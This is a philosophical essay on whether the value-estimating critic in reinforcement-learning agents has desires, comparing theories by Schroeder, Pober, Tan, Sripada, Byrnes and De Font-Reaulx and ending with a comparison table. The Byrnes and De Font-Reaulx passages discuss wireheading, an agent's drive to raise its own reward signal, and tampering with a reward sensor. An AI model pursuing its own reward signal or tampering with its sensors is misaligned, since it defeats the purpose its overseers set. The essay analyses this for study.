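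Bootstrapping complicates this because the critic's estimates help to trigger learning. When an agent that values the junction at 6.5 enters R, the TD error is 0.5 before any reward has arrived. R therefore seems to act as a reward, but on Schroeder's theory the agent would want R only for what it leads to. Schroeder's intrinsic desires, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes them, involve representations that can keep producing reward signals without a continued link to anything else, whereas R stops producing a positive error once the critic learns that only 4 follows.

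Pober makes the critic relevant to desire again by revising the theory so that wanting something is expecting, through the reward system, that it will be rewarding. Pober gives two examples. Marge expects to hate frogs' legs, tries them to please a host, and loves them. Homer's mouth waters at a chocolate bar he loved as a child, but when he eats it he finds it far too sweet. The original theory implies that Marge had wanted frogs' legs all along and that Homer did not want the chocolate bar. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that Marge and Homer were mistaken about what they wanted, but Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and Marge came to want frogs' legs.

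Pober's main argument is that a desire has to move someone before they get what they want, and the reward they receive comes too late to do this. In an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the correct lever when a light blinked. At first, their dopamine cells responded when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the cells responded to the light instead, which came early enough to prompt the action.

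One objection is that predictions are true or false, so they cannot be desires. Pober replies that a state's content is distinct from its use. A person can both believe and want that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. As with Smith's example of the cup, a grey morning should end the belief but not the desire. The two states have the same content, so a prediction can be a desire if it plays the right role.

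The two versions disagree about the agent with the misjudged critic. Judged by the rewards it receives, the agent wants L more, since L yields 6 and R yields 4, but judged by the rewards it expects, it wants R more. Pober describes addiction similarly, as a condition in which the reward system overestimates the reward a drug will deliver. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that some of an addicted person's motivation does not come from desire, which reduces the blame that person deserves. On Pober's version that motivation is desire, so the person cannot be excused on this ground.

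Pober's definition of desire seems to cover a PPO critic, which estimates expected reward but never acts. The argument for the definition does not cover it, however. Pober's revised theory bases desire on expected reward because expected reward causes action, and in PPO the part that acts never receives the critic's estimate. The best argument for the revised theory thus relies on the same link to action as the control argument. A pure baseline critic also fails another of Pober's conditions, that signs of future reward must trigger learning, because an agent that learns from full returns learns only after the rewards arrive.

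Tan applies the original reward theory to an actor-critic program that balances a pole on a moving cart, and concludes that the program can plausibly have desires. Much of the case is an argument that the program has representations, because it keeps the pole upright under varied conditions, learned to do so from feedback, and relies on internal quantities that match facts about reward. In Tan's program, unlike in standard A2C, the actor receives the critic's estimate for each action and favours the action with the higher estimate. This gives the critic control over action, so the example cannot show whether a critic's role in learning alone would be enough for desire.

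### What the desire would be for

If a greedy or searching agent has something like a desire, the obvious candidate for what it desires is reward, since the critic estimates reward. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, holds that the reward function sets what an agent seeks for its own sake, and that the agent's values are learned predictions about how to get it. An agent rewarded for cheese and not for grapes might choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but it could not choose them knowingly and competently. On this view, the agent that turns right at the junction is seeking reward and is mistaken about where to find it.

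That description is natural while the agent is learning, because each low reward makes its choices fit the reward function better. It is less convincing for a frozen greedy agent, which keeps choosing a room after engineers cut the reward there because rewards no longer change anything in the agent.

"Reward" is also ambiguous. Sripada distinguishes reward signals, which are in the head, from reward objects, which are in the world. Someone may become attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, through time spent with their father and friends. The team then becomes a source of reward signals, but the person cares about the team itself.

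Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains how an agent trained on reward can come to want other things. It describes an agent called DEDRA, who acts on her desires, and a demon that edits them. If DEDRA values something at 10 points and it brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers her desire for it. DEDRA's desires correspond to the learned value function and reward predictions, and the demon corresponds to the update rule. The whole system maximises reward, but DEDRA makes the plans, and she wants whatever the demon has made her want.

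The demon does not understand the world, so when a reward is higher or lower than predicted, it adjusts the value of whatever DEDRA is thinking about. Food and friendship can gain value this way, and so can the reward signal itself, if she knows about it. Byrnes therefore expects some agents to have, alongside other desires, a weak drive to increase their own reward signal, which is known as wireheading. A strong drive, in which the agent cares only about reward, is less likely, partly because the demon stops adjusting values once something predicts the reward well. For example, a child who has learned that sweets predict a certain pleasure may later learn that brain signals predict it too, but will not automatically start wanting those signals.

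At the junction, the update that lowers the estimate for R does the demon's work. Freezing the parameters removes the demon but leaves the desire. This describes the frozen agent better than saying that it still seeks reward. But Byrnes uses "desire" for anything that leads an agent to take one possible action rather than another, which would also cover a policy with no critic. The picture is therefore more useful for identifying what a critic desires than for showing that it desires anything.

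The demon's crude method also makes that object uncertain. Suppose the critic overrates R because R has a red door, like several rooms that gave high reward earlier in training. The agent might then be pursuing R, red doors, or the reward it associates with them. Moving the red door to L would help distinguish pursuit of R from pursuit of red doors. If a searching agent then headed for L, it would be better described as having pursued rooms with red doors. For a greedy critic that stores a value only for "right", we can say at most that the desire is for turning right. Reward could be the object only for an agent that can represent reward as distinct from the rooms and doors that accompany it.

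De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposes another object for the desires of people and animals. Researchers expect reward both to provide simple signals for learning and to be what the agent ultimately aims at. If innate signals did both, love and science would only be ways of triggering the signals that food and sex trigger, and an ideal life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. If reward were the satisfaction of a person's goals, it would be hard to explain how anyone learned those goals, since learning already needs something to aim at.

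De Font-Reaulx's solution is to treat reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity called basic value, which is what the mind aims at. Similarly, signals from the retina inform us about distance, but they are not what we see. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, without tasting anything. Basic value does not have to be a real property of the world, just as a person can always pursue holiness even if nothing is holy.

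The difference would appear at the junction if a faulty sensor added 3 to every reward reading at R. A standard critic would learn a value of 7 for R, which would be correct because the reading is the reward it has to predict. An agent that treated rewards as evidence could learn about the fault, subtract 3, value R at 4 and turn left. It would also have no reason to tamper with its sensor, since a false reading would only mislead it about what it wanted.

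De Font-Reaulx points out that in the standard framework a single number serves as both the agent's basic value and its reward signal. None of the critics in the earlier sections estimates a separate basic value, so there is no reason to say that they aim at one. Designers could build an agent that estimates one, but ordinary temporal-difference learning would find the right values only if the reward signals were correct on average. For example, an agent whose basic value was healthy eating would learn the wrong values if its reward signal tracked sugar.

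### The four roles under each account

The table covers agents that are still learning. Its baseline critic works with full returns, and its leaf evaluator learns from final results, as AlphaZero's does. Pleasure-based theories are left out because no role gives a critic pleasure, unless pleasure is itself a kind of value estimate.

| Account of desire | Baseline | Gradient for an actor | Greedy choice | Leaf evaluator |
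|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act | No: the actor chooses without it | No: it changes later actions by changing the actor | Yes, in the simple version: the highest estimate decides the action | Yes, in the refined version: the agent takes whatever route its model shows |
| Seeing something as good | Weakly: it rates states, but a higher rating makes the same return count for less | Partly: training treats higher-rated actions as better | Largely: the agent treats the highest-rated action as best | Largely: it rates outcomes, and the agent prefers routes to the better ones |
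| Directing attention | No: the actor does not use it to select what to examine | No: it changes the actor's output, not what the actor examines | No: the agent compares all the available actions | Partly: the search examines highly rated lines more often, but also finds evidence against them |
| Value used in decisions, as in *Pleasure and Desire* | Weakly: it represents value, but only learning uses it | Weakly: it does more of the teaching, but no decision consults it | Yes: the choice rule compares its values | Yes: it evaluates outcomes that the agent has only simulated |
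| Original reward theory | No: the algorithm subtracts it from the return | No: it passes on what it learned from the reward function | No: it predicts rewards but does not determine what counts as one | No: the rules of the game determine the result it learns to predict |
| Pober's revised theory | Weakly: it expects reward, but its expectations neither trigger learning nor cause action | Partly: its expectations drive learning but do not directly cause action | Yes: its expectations drive learning and cause action | Largely: its expectations cause action, but its own training waits for the result |
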